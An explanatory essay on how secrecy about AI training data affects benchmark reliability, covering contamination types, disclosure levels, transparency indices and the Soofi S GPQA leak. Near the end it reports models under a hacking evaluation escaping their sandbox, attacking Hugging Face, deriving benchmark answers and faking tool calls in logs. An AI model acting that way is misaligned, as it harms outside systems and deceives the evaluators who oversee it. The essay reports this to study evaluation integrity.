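# Transparency and Secrecy about AI Training, and What They Mean for Reliable Benchmarks

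## How AI benchmarks work and what developers disclose

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they launch a model, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical publications, describes a growing reliance on benchmarks for assurances that a model is safe. A score can mislead if the model learned the answers beforehand. Whether it did depends on its training data, which includes web text, licensed text, synthetic text and practice tasks. Developers rarely publish this data, so most benchmark builders do not know what it contained. Some researchers want developers to tell benchmark builders what went into a model. Developers answer that secrecy protects against misuse and copying. Others propose a compromise in which developers disclose selected facts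 to selected people.

### What a score measures

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and describes each as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In its worked example, the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference answer. Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so the score has to serve as evidence of it. Researchers call the strength of that evidence construct validity, a term from psychological testing.

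The items in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of possible items. People use GSM8K, for example, to learn how a model would do on similar word problems. If a model answers 90% of a fair sample correctly, it will probably answer about 90% of the unsampled problems too. That inference is unreliable if the model has trained on the sampled problems and their answers, because the score may then reflect memorized answers, which don't help with new problems.

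Machine-learning researchers long kept test items new to their models by splitting a dataset in two, training models on one part (the training set) and scoring them on the other (the test set). TIMIT, a speech dataset whose first prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had such a split, according to the textbook *Fairness and machine learning* (2021). *Training on the Test Task* (2024) calls training on the test set the most notorious breach of this procedure.

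A developer can also compromise a test set without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best test score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the chosen version's test error will then understate its true error, sometimes substantially.

### Who chooses the training data

Under the old procedure, one designer generally chose both the training data and the test data, and anyone could compare the two to check that they were separate. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how this changed when developers began to train language models on text from across the web. Developers now choose the training data and often keep it secret, while outsiders write the tests and often publish them. A tester would want roughly the reverse, with public training data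 and secret tests.

Moritz Hardt's essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that testers neither know nor control what a model trained on, so a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. The preparation Hardt describes doesn't have to include the test questions, since training on similar questions is enough to distort a ranking if one model had much more of it than another.

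Train-test overlap is the extent to which a benchmark's test items appear in a model's training data. Contamination is broader and covers any route, other than the ability being tested, by which information about the answers reaches the model and can raise its score. It therefore includes the selection effect described above. Overlap alone does not prove that a score is too high, since a model may train on a question once and retain nothing useful from it.

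Test material can enter at several stages of training. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it copied from the web. Benchmark builders commonly post their test sets on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where a developer's web crawler may copy them. Zhang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks draw on material that was already public. For example, the reading test SQuAD uses Wikipedia passages. A model can therefore train on the underlying passages even if the developer never copied the benchmark. By Bean and colleagues' count, about four in ten benchmarks take items from earlier benchmarks or other existing sources.

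Developers can use synthetic text, which they generate with existing models, in pre-training or in later stages. Google told Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), for its *Google Transparency Report*, that it made synthetic data for Gemini 2.5 with its Gemini 1.5 and 2.X models. If an older model had learned a test question, its output could carry the question into a newer model's training data, perhaps in different words. A filter that looks for exact copies would miss a reworded question.

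In post-training, the model learns from worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, or practice tasks that reward it for success. A practice task may closely resemble a benchmark item or be identical to one. Benchmark questions can also enter the training data through testing. To run a benchmark on a closed model, a tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues note that the developer may store these questions and train later models on them.

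### Open weights, open data and model internals

Some developers let anyone download their models, which people often call "open". These developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Open-weight models may come without any of their training data, but open-data models include it, so anyone can search that data for a test question.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The report also describes an exception outside that group, a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together.

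Islam and Zaman (2026) found a similar divide in *What Carries Forward?*, an October 2026 audit that scored the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria, nearly all of them about how the developer pre-trained the model. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average. The 14 releases that also gave substantial access to training code and data resources, or enough information to reproduce the training, met 16.07. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this difference follows from how they defined the groups, because some of the criteria cover the same code and data. Still, the size of the gap shows that being able to download a model's weights has little to do with knowing what data it was trained on.

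Some investigators also have access to a model's internals, which include its weights, its activations (the intermediate values computed as it processes an input), the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text, and any reasoning text that the developer does not publish. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect most of these. A customer of a closed model usually receives only finished answers and at most some of the probabilities. An investigator can use internals to study how a model reacts to a test question, which may give clues about what it trained on, but internals do not contain a list of the training documents.

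### Levels of data disclosure

"Disclosing the training data" can mean anything from publishing a paragraph of description to releasing the files themselves. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels. Suppose a benchmark builder writes this question: "A baker fills seven trays with 18 rolls each, drops one tray, and packs the remaining rolls in bags of six. How many bags does she fill?" The builder posts the question and its answer, 18, in a public code repository. A company later trains a model and reports its score on the benchmark. The table uses invented details about the company to show what the builder might learn at each level.

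| Level | What the developer discloses | What the builder learns about the baker question |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | Size, kinds of sources, use of synthetic data, cleaning and filtering | The data include public code repositories, and the developer filtered out known benchmarks. The question may have come in, and the filter may have caught it. |
| 1b: supply chain | How, when and from whom the data came; licences, vendors, data workers | A vendor supplied thousands of school mathematics problems. The builder can ask where the vendor got them. |
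| 2a: membership access | A yes or no to whether a given text is in the data | Whether the data hold a text that matches the question. |
| 2b: subset access | A portion of the data, or the prompts used to generate some of it | What the practice problems look like. A random 1% sample has a one-in-a-hundred chance of including a single copy of the question. |
| 2c: full access | The entire dataset for one or more parts of training | Every copy, paraphrase or translation that the builder's own search can find. |

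Shen and colleagues also match the levels to purposes. For general assurance that a model's training data do not overlap with tests, they set the minimum at level 1a, an account of how the developer processed the data. Relying on this account amounts to taking the developer's word that a filter worked. To check for particular test items, such as the baker question, a benchmark builder needs level 2a, which lets the builder try out the filter on them. No law required level 2a when Shen and colleagues wrote.

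Even a membership query has limits, because the answer depends on what counts as a match. Shen and colleagues call overlap a fuzzy concept for this reason. If the data contained the same problem about a florist with seven buckets of 18 roses, a search for the baker's wording would return "no", although a model that had memorised the florist's answer would have an advantage. Approximate matching would catch more such cases, but it would also flag ordinary arithmetic problems unrelated to the benchmark.

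A model's behaviour is weak evidence for or against a developer's description of its training data. A model may have memorised a text and still not reproduce it on request, and Shen and colleagues cite work in which models produced specific passages word for word that were not in their training data. Verifying the answers to membership queries therefore requires the data behind them. At level 2c, the remaining doubt is whether the disclosure is complete, because a developer could open its whole pre-training collection and leave out the post-training tasks.

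### How much developers disclose now

The broadest regular measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator records whether a company has disclosed a particular fact about how it builds, tests or distributes its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition as of early December 2026, scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69 out of 100, after 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the Index's highest score to date, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

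The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies' behaviour changed, because the team rewrote the test between editions. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine stayed the same. Several of the revised indicators are stricter. In 2024, for instance, a company earned a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, even an incomplete one, whereas in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it specifically optimised in post-training.

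The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the Index, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Based on published scores, the average for the nine companies in both editions fell about six points, from about 55 in 2024 to about 49 in 2025, while the overall average fell seventeen.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of the 16 companies that submitted none, the Stanford team compiled reports from public sources for six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, and left the other ten, including Apple and Microsoft, unscored. The team's reports scored about half as much as those that companies wrote themselves, probably in part because they lacked facts that the companies would have supplied.

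Even so, some companies did become less transparent. Wan and colleagues' most controlled comparison uses the same companies and the unchanged indicators, and they give examples of facts that companies stopped disclosing. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) but gave no figure for its newer model in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power.

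The indicators on data matter more to benchmark builders than the overall score, and companies did especially badly on them. They earned 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15% for describing its properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for describing these properties. Information about architecture is much easier to find. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also graded the documentation of 39 models and gave them an average of 97.0% for architecture and 48.4% for training and data. Only seven of those models came with a full account of how the developer had curated the data.

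One indicator in the 2025 Index covers train-test overlap. To earn the point, a company must state the amount of overlap for every capability benchmark on which it reports a score, and explain in general terms how it measured that overlap. No company earned the point. In a description that Stanford CRFM reproduces, Google said it had searched the Gemini 2.5 training data for shared word sequences and passages of similar meaning, and that it also reported results on its own non-public tests. The scorers gave Google zero because it did not state an amount. On the scale of Shen and colleagues, Google had supplied part of level 1a. A benchmark builder could learn that Google used a filter, but not how much of any given test the filter had found.

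None of the 41 models in Islam and Zaman's audit, which covers releases as late as summer 2026, met the overlap criterion, though some developers had published figures for selected benchmarks. The omission matters less for models with searchable data, because outsiders can measure the overlap themselves. Some newer releases also disclose less than their predecessors. When Islam and Zaman compared each release with the previous one in the same family, the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the data sources and gave the proportion drawn from each. Its later Llama reports give only broad descriptions or proportions by category, which are too coarse for a benchmark builder to tell whether a particular website was among the sources.

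## The case for disclosure to benchmark builders

In a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer reporting a score on a public test set should release the model's training data, publish an overlap statistic for that test set, or do both. An overlap statistic is the developer's own figure for how much of a benchmark it found in its training data. The request is fairly narrow, since the developer would still choose which benchmarks to report and how to measure the overlap, and would not have to publish figures for benchmarks it did not use.

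Zhang and colleagues want a norm for reporting overlap like the one for confidence intervals. Statisticians expect anyone who publishes an estimate to include a range that shows how far chance could have moved it. Zhang and colleagues prefer such a norm to reporting rules that a third party imposes. The comparison is imperfect because a reader can usually recompute a confidence interval from the score and the number of questions, but nobody can recompute an overlap statistic without the training data.

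They also argue that secrecy reduces trust in developers, including those who did nothing wrong. After OpenAI's o3 model did well on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, critics accused the company of cheating and OpenAI denied it. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because they did not have the training data. In another of their examples, Anthropic had announced a breakthrough on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a hidden string of text in a computer system. The research group Transluce then found that Claude 3.5 had "solved" some broken tasks by giving memorised answers.

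### Working back from a score

Simple arithmetic shows why overlap matters to a reader. Let *f* be the fraction of a benchmark's questions that were in the training data. Then:

observed score = *f* × accuracy on seen questions + (1 − *f*) × accuracy on new questions

Suppose a model scores 80% overall and gets 95% of the seen questions right. If *f* is 0, its accuracy on new questions is 80%. If *f* is 0.3, the seen questions contribute 28.5 points and the other 51.5 come from the remaining 70% of the benchmark, so accuracy on new questions is about 74%. If *f* is 0.6, accuracy on new questions is 57.5%. An outsider who sees the 80% but does not know *f* cannot tell which of these figures is right.

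The same ignorance can lead readers to rank two models in the wrong order. A rival that scored 76% without having seen any of the questions would come second on the leaderboard, but if *f* were 0.3, it would do better than the leader on new questions. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 80% runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%, so overlap could mislead a reader by more than the chance error that statisticians already expect people to report.

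A reader who knows only *f* can still calculate the model's minimum accuracy on the new questions. If the overall score is 80% and *f* is 0.3, the model answered at least 71% of the new questions correctly, even if it got every seen question right. If *f* is 0.6, the minimum is 50%. A developer can remove the remaining uncertainty by reporting accuracy separately for the seen and new questions.

We still can't tell from those two accuracies how many points the model gained from exposure, because the seen questions may be easier. For instance, websites may copy old and familiar questions more often than obscure ones. Suppose that when *f* is 0.3, the model would have answered 90% of the seen questions correctly without that exposure. It would then have scored 78.5% on the whole benchmark, so exposure would have added only 1.5 points. If the seen questions were no easier than the rest, exposure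 would have added more than six points. One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether a comparable model that saw none of the questions also does better on the ones the first model saw.

Occasionally the questions carry dates, so outsiders can estimate both accuracies themselves. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from the programming site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that GPT-4 later turned out to solve all ten problems in a set from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, but that alone does not easily explain a fall from all to none.

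### Which developers report overlap

Zhang and colleagues examined 30 developers to find out how common reporting was. For each, they took the latest flagship model that had published results on public benchmarks before 1 September 2024. They searched the developer's papers, technical reports and websites for any account of overlap. If they found none, they invited the developer to point out anything the search had missed or to publish something new.

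Nine models passed. Four passed because their developers had released the training data: Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, RedPajama-INCITE from Together AI, and StarCoder 2 from the BigCode project. The other five passed because their developers had published an analysis: GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence. Apple had described filtering out test questions before training, which Zhang and colleagues treated as a reported overlap of zero. Three of the nine developers supplied new information only after the team contacted them.

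The remaining 21 models failed, according to the paper's table (its text gives the number as 23). Google had described an analysis for Gemini 1.5 Pro in too little detail, and the other 20 developers had published no analysis.

Zhang and colleagues applied a lenient test, checking whether a developer had reported a meaningful figure and explained the method, but not whether the method was good. OpenAI passed for GPT-4, although the model's Codeforces result is one of their main examples of a misleading claim. This weakens their suggestion that overlap statistics would have exposed such cases, since OpenAI did analyse contamination and still vouched for a score that GPT-4 did not match on newer problems.

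According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), no company in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index earned the point for train-test overlap. Four of them, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, had passed Zhang and colleagues' test with earlier models than the ones the Index covered (o3, Llama 4, Qwen 3 and Palmyra X5). The Index is stricter than that test, so a company could have disclosed exactly as much as before and still failed.

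Even where developers publish figures, readers cannot easily compare them, because each developer measures overlap in its own way. Zhang and colleagues tried to organise a common protocol with shared benchmarks and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, which the team attributes to a lack of incentives. A company that publishes a high overlap figure casts doubt on its own score, which rivals can avoid by publishing nothing.

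### What benchmark builders would do with the information

Benchmark builders, like people who read scores, need to know about the training data. They need this information while they are still writing the test, because it affects which source material they can use, how recent the questions must be, what format to use, and how different the questions must be from the practice tasks that developers use in post-training.

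*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) is useful for going through these choices because it sorts contamination into five types (direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired) by which precautions fail against each. One example, adapted from the paper, is a benchmark that describes a patient's symptoms and asks which gene is responsible. The builder writes the questions from published case reports.

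In direct contamination, the training data contain the benchmark's own questions and answers, in any wording. Angulo and colleagues classify contamination as direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. A translated copy of a gene question therefore counts, because the translator must have had the question. If the developer let the builder search the data or answered queries about particular texts, the builder could replace the exposed questions, but would not learn how much they had raised the model's score. In one experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, contamination raised scores about two and a half times as much in a model with eight billion parameters as in one with one billion, so a builder cannot apply the same correction to every model.

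Even if a builder keeps every question secret, the model may have trained on the material behind the questions, a problem called derivative contamination. A model trained on the case reports behind a medical benchmark, for example, may recall which gene went with which symptoms instead of working it out. Even a plain list of training sources would help. A builder who knew that the data included a certain archive of medical journals could take cases from elsewhere, or write questions that require evidence from several reports. In medicine and law, however, experts usually establish the right answer in public documents before anyone writes a test, so the builder may not find a source that developers haven't used. The builder also can't tell from a list of sources whether the model recalled a particular answer or reasoned its way to it.

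Training dates matter most when a benchmark question requires a prediction. A builder might supply the evidence available in 2024 and ask which gene researchers would go on to identify. A model trained on text from after the discovery can draw the answer from that text, even if the question is new and shares no wording with the training data. Angulo and colleagues call this temporal contamination. To avoid it, the builder needs to know when the training data ends. Developers state cut-off dates, but outsiders cannot verify them, and a single date can mislead if post-training used later material. If developers gave a reliable cut-off date for each stage of training, builders could use only outcomes that nobody knew at the latest of those dates. They would still have to judge whether earlier publications had made the outcome easy to guess.

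Distributional contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions are new, but the model has trained on so many in the same format that it can skip the reasoning they were meant to require. Angulo and colleagues point to models that do well on newly written word problems but often fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. With a sample of the post-training tasks, a benchmark builder could see which formats the model had practised and choose a different one.

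Disclosure cannot settle how similar training data can be to test questions before the similarity is too much, because a fair test of arithmetic cannot penalise a model for having practised arithmetic. Angulo and colleagues set no threshold, but they propose a check that requires no training data. Before scoring, the tester chooses a set of changes to the questions that leave the tested skill the same, and then reports scores on both the original and the altered questions. A gap too large to be explained by chance suggests, but does not prove, that the model relied on the familiar pattern.

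The last type, acquired contamination, happens during the test. A model with web access might look up the case report, or find the benchmark's answers in a file on the test machine. The evidence for this is in the run's logs, so a builder could have the entire training set and still not know whether a score was contaminated.

An incident in July 2026 shows how models can acquire a benchmark's answers and where knowledge of their training would have helped. Models that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Angulo and colleagues report that the models had also worked out how the benchmark generates the answer to each task, which OpenAI said could be done from the benchmark's published code. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations,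 estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they studied contained tool calls that the models had deliberately faked, which makes logs less reliable as evidence. OpenAI later reported that training had rewarded searches for hidden files and evaluation code. A tester who knew this beforehand would have had reason to expect trouble, but not to conclude that any particular run was compromised.

The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for direct, derivative and temporal contamination, which testers cannot check alone because only the developer has the corpus or can verify the cut-off date. Testers can check for distributional contamination by altering their own questions, and for acquired contamination by reviewing their own logs. Angulo and colleagues have published a form on which whoever reports a score marks each type as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. An outside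 tester will often have to enter "unknown" for the first three types.

### What reports say about contamination

Angulo and colleagues also measured how often reports address these types. They examined 12 system cards (the reports developers publish alongside their models), 20 papers introducing benchmarks, and 9 third-party evaluations, for a total of 41 documents. Two coders who had not helped design the scheme each coded every document independently. To keep long system cards comparable with short papers, they looked only at the first capability score in each document and recorded whether the document described the relevant precautions fully, partly or not at all. The disclosure rates cover the 38 documents that remained after exclusions.

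Only two of the 38 documents, both benchmark papers, fully described a precaution against direct contamination, and another six mentioned one. No document covered all five types. None of the twelve system cards mentioned direct contamination in connection with the score the coders examined.

The two coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items on the coding sheet. When one coder went through five documents a second time, kappa against the original codes was 0.84.

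Some of the low kappa values are less alarming than they look. The coders gave the same code for derivative contamination in 79% of cases, but kappa was zero because almost every code was "absent", and two people who both write "absent" nearly every time will often agree by chance. The disagreement over acquired contamination was real, and the coders frequently differed on whether the model had any means of reaching outside information. Depending on how one resolves their disputes, the share of documents that fully describe a precaution against acquired contamination ranges from zero to 45%. For derivative contamination, the share is zero however one resolves the disputes, so the audit is better evidence that few reports address derivative contamination than it is for a precise rate on acquired contamination.

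Looking at one score per document also misses discussion elsewhere in the same report. According to online notes also titled *Benchmark Contamination*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers contamination at some length. Anthropic filtered its training data, accepted that some leakage was inevitable, and chose a different check for each affected benchmark. For the programming benchmark SWE-bench, it had Claude compare each solution with the reference solution and rate it for signs of memorisation. This kind of check may help a reader interpret the score, but it doesn't provide the overlap figure that Zhang and colleagues ask for, and a builder can't use it to choose source material for the next test. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the training data and methods for the later Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

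### Searching a corpus of trillions of words

A sceptic may object that builders couldn't use the training data even if they had it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) describes a model, Soofi S, trained on about 27 trillion tokens, which is more text than anyone could read.

One standard method for searching the corpus is to build an index that lists every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. To look up a phrase, the computer compares it with the entry in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. About 45 comparisons are enough for 27 trillion positions. The index takes a lot of computation to build and a lot of space to store, but someone only has to build it once, and each search afterwards is fast.

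A tool can also check whether a passage is probably in the training data without having the full text. It can store short numerical fingerprints of the data's passages and look for a test question's fingerprints among them. Islam and Zaman mention one such tool, Data Portraits, which Marone and Van Durme introduced in 2023. Islam and Zaman also cite a 2021 audit of C4, a public collection of web text, in which researchers found benchmark contamination and unexpected sources.

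Zhang and colleagues ran their own search on the Pile, an open corpus from EleutherAI, using code that anyone can download. They found very different kinds of matches. For MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, they found the central statement of an algebra question. For a benchmark of law-school admission questions, they found the stock phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list". One match for the programming benchmark HumanEval was the definition of a prime number, and matches for a set of online comments included sentences from news stories.

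Only some of these matches would give a model an unfair advantage. The stock phrase doesn't reveal an answer, though it suggests that the corpus contains admission tests or something similar. A developer's overlap statistic could count all of these matches together. If the data is open, a builder can read each match and decide whether to drop the question.

Like the search for the baker question, these searches tend to miss reworded text. Researchers have begun using methods that compare meaning, for instance by asking a language model whether two passages pose the same problem. These methods need more computing than a text search, so it helps to know which part of the corpus to examine.

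### The GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data

Soofi S became a test of whether outsiders can use published data. A German consortium built the model with government funding and published a list of its data sources, with the amount of text from each. One source was QA-base, a dataset the team made by rewording practice questions from the training sets of 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Droste and colleagues note that the developers of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 used comparable material.

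The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) first reported the release on 13 July. Soon afterwards, people looking through the published dataset found reworded test questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, including some from its GPQA Diamond subset. Droste and colleagues checked the finding against their own records and confirmed it in a revised report, which The Decoder covered on 24 July.

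The mistake came from a default label on Hugging Face. GPQA has no practice questions, and its test questions are in a single file that Hugging Face labels "train". The team's software selected data by label, so it treated the test questions as training data. When the team audited the rest of QA-base, it found the same mistake with three more benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. The team had not reported scores on any of these, but it disclosed the problem so that nobody else would misread the model's results on them.

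The developers had noticed nothing wrong during training. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 in the phase that included QA-base, but this looked ordinary because its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points in the same phase. At launch, The Decoder reported that the model beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, and credited the consortium's data for the lead. The team has since removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison.

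Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, one of the project's participants, cites the episode as evidence that openness works. It is good evidence that openness helps people detect leaks. If the consortium had released only the weights, outsiders would have seen a plausible score and had little reason to question it. The episode does not show how much the leak raised the score, because the team reports no version of the model trained without the GPQA questions.

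The way the team organised the data also matters, because readers could go straight to QA-base, a separate, named dataset built from benchmarks. It held about 3.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.05% of the text the team had assembled for that phase. If the team had published the same text within an unsorted collection of trillions of tokens, a reader would have had to search for GPQA specifically, using a method that recognises reworded questions.

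An overlap statistic would probably not have worked as well as the data. Most developers compute one by looking for shared sequences of words, and the leaked questions were paraphrases, some in German. The team now screens its data for shared word sequences before training, which might miss a similar leak. Its more useful correction is to check each dataset against a list of the files that actually contain practice questions. Zhang and colleagues would accept either a statistic or the data from a developer, but in this case the data allowed outsiders to find an error the developer did not know it had made.

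Publication also lets readers see benchmark preparation that wasn't a mistake. The corrected QA-base still contains reworded practice questions for other benchmarks, so Soofi S may have an advantage on those benchmarks over a model that wasn't trained on such questions. Readers can account for this when comparing the two models, provided the other model's developer has been equally open.

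## The case for secrecy

The Soofi S consortium published its training data, which let outsiders find a mistake. Competitors, lawyers and anyone who might want to build a dangerous model also got access to the data, and the case for secrecy is based on what they could do with it.

Developers withhold the data list, which names their sources, and the data recipe, which records how they filtered those sources, in what proportions they mixed them, and how they made synthetic text and practice tasks. Many also withhold the model's weights and the reasoning text it produces before it answers. A good reason for hiding one of these may not justify hiding another. The overlap statistic that Zhang and colleagues want would reveal much less than any of them.

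### Misuse

The most serious argument for secrecy is that published recipes and weights would help other people build dangerous systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2017, when the leading companies still published much of their research. He worried about a close race to build very advanced AI. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to make it controllable. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the developer can take that time. If everyone has the same code and methods, several rivals may be only weeks behind, and at least one would probably go ahead without the safety work.

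Bostrom added that once developers share the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. He said little else about data, but it follows that a developer that also published its data would give up one of its few remaining advantages.

He still expected openness to do more good than harm in the near term, and he favoured sharing safety techniques. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, which helps society prepare but may speed up the race. An overlap statistic is a form of openness on capabilities because it helps people judge what a model can do, but it gives rivals no method to copy.

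*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes judging individual disclosures by comparing how much they help attackers with how much they help defenders. Attackers gain little from knowledge they cannot use or would have obtained anyway. Defenders gain little if no good defence exists or if it is too hard to spread. Publishing a software flaw often improves security because a programmer can write a patch within weeks and computers can install it automatically. But criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

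Proponents of secrecy expect publication to help most the people who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. For example, a well-funded state agency could probably work out its own method for creating practice tasks that teach a model to hack, and a lone criminal without computing power could not use a published one. A small group that can retrain an open-weight model, but doesn't know which tasks to train it on, might gain a great deal.

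In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published a measurement of how much such data matters. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), the company removed hacking-related material from both the training text and the practice tasks of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

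The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the new ability in place. The unfiltered version beat K3 by 57.2 points, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The rest of the gain must have come from training Moonshot kept, which presumably includes a lot of ordinary programming. The test may understate the effect of the hacking material, because the unfiltered version had little room left to score higher. Still, the figures suggest that a recipe for hacking data would be worth less to an attacker than the weights of a model that is simply good at coding.

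Moonshot had to make the cuts before the release because nobody can recall a model, or a dataset, that people have downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, calls the risk of misuse from open models "persistent and irreversible", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In defense of open-weight models, the signatories of an open letter quoted by the programmer Simon Willison argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities.

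That dispute is mostly about weights, which benchmark builders don't need to measure overlap. Moonshot's announcement is closer to what they need. The company disclosed what kind of material it had removed, from which stages of training, and how the removal affected a score, all without publishing the material. An overlap statistic would be similarly harmless, because learning that 12% of a hacking benchmark was in a developer's training data doesn't teach anyone how to hack. A list of the matching tasks would be more sensitive, because it might direct readers to working attacks.

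Concern about misuse may even be a reason to publish the statistic for benchmarks of this kind. Companies and governments use the scores to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and they may decide wrongly if they don't know how many of the tasks were in the model's training data.

### The recipe as a competitive asset

OpenAI stopped publishing details of its training with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, which withheld the model's size, hardware, training method and dataset construction because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI said it planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

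Data recipes are valuable because they are expensive to find. Developers train trial models on different data mixtures, compare the results and discard most of the mixtures. A rival who obtains the final recipe gets the benefit without paying for the failed experiments. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports that Kimi K3 improved scaling efficiency roughly 2.5-fold over the previous generation, and credits the gain to data recipes, architecture and training methods. Moonshot published the model's weights and code but, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, released only its methodology for collecting the training datasets, not the datasets themselves. So a company that gives away its model may still think its data is worth keeping secret, though fear of lawsuits could explain the same choice.

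Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, counts architectural details, training recipes and full datasets among the more commercially sensitive facts about a model. Toner leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. She points out that a secret technique may fit into a single sentence, so a developer can give away a lot in a short document. Two weeks before she testified in April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training datasets to leading American developers.

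Trade-secret law gives companies a further reason to say little. It protects information only if the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, so a company that publishes how it trained a model loses the protection. xAI has made this argument in court against a California disclosure law. Bostrom describes the economic concern behind such protection, which is that companies have less reason to pay for research if rivals can copy a discovery at once. But he notes that openness saves companies from duplicating each other's work, and he is unsure whether a general rule in favour of openness would slow progress or speed it up.

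Current system cards mostly follow the GPT-4 precedent. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, lists kinds of training data, including public web pages, non-public data from third parties, and text that Anthropic generated. It doesn't name the sources or give their proportions. DeepLearning.AI's entry for Claude Mythos 5 suggests that Anthropic has not become more forthcoming since.

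These reasons for secrecy don't require a developer to hide its overlap statistics. The GPT-4 report didn't disclose how OpenAI built its training dataset, but it included tables showing how much of each exam OpenAI had found in the dataset. A rival could read those percentages and still not know where OpenAI got its text or how it filtered it.

Toner reaches a similar conclusion about risk information in general. She opposes forcing companies to publish information that would damage their competitiveness, but says that most information of public interest wouldn't do so if companies disclosed it appropriately. Her examples include the results of capability tests. She doesn't mention overlap, but readers need to know about it to interpret those results.

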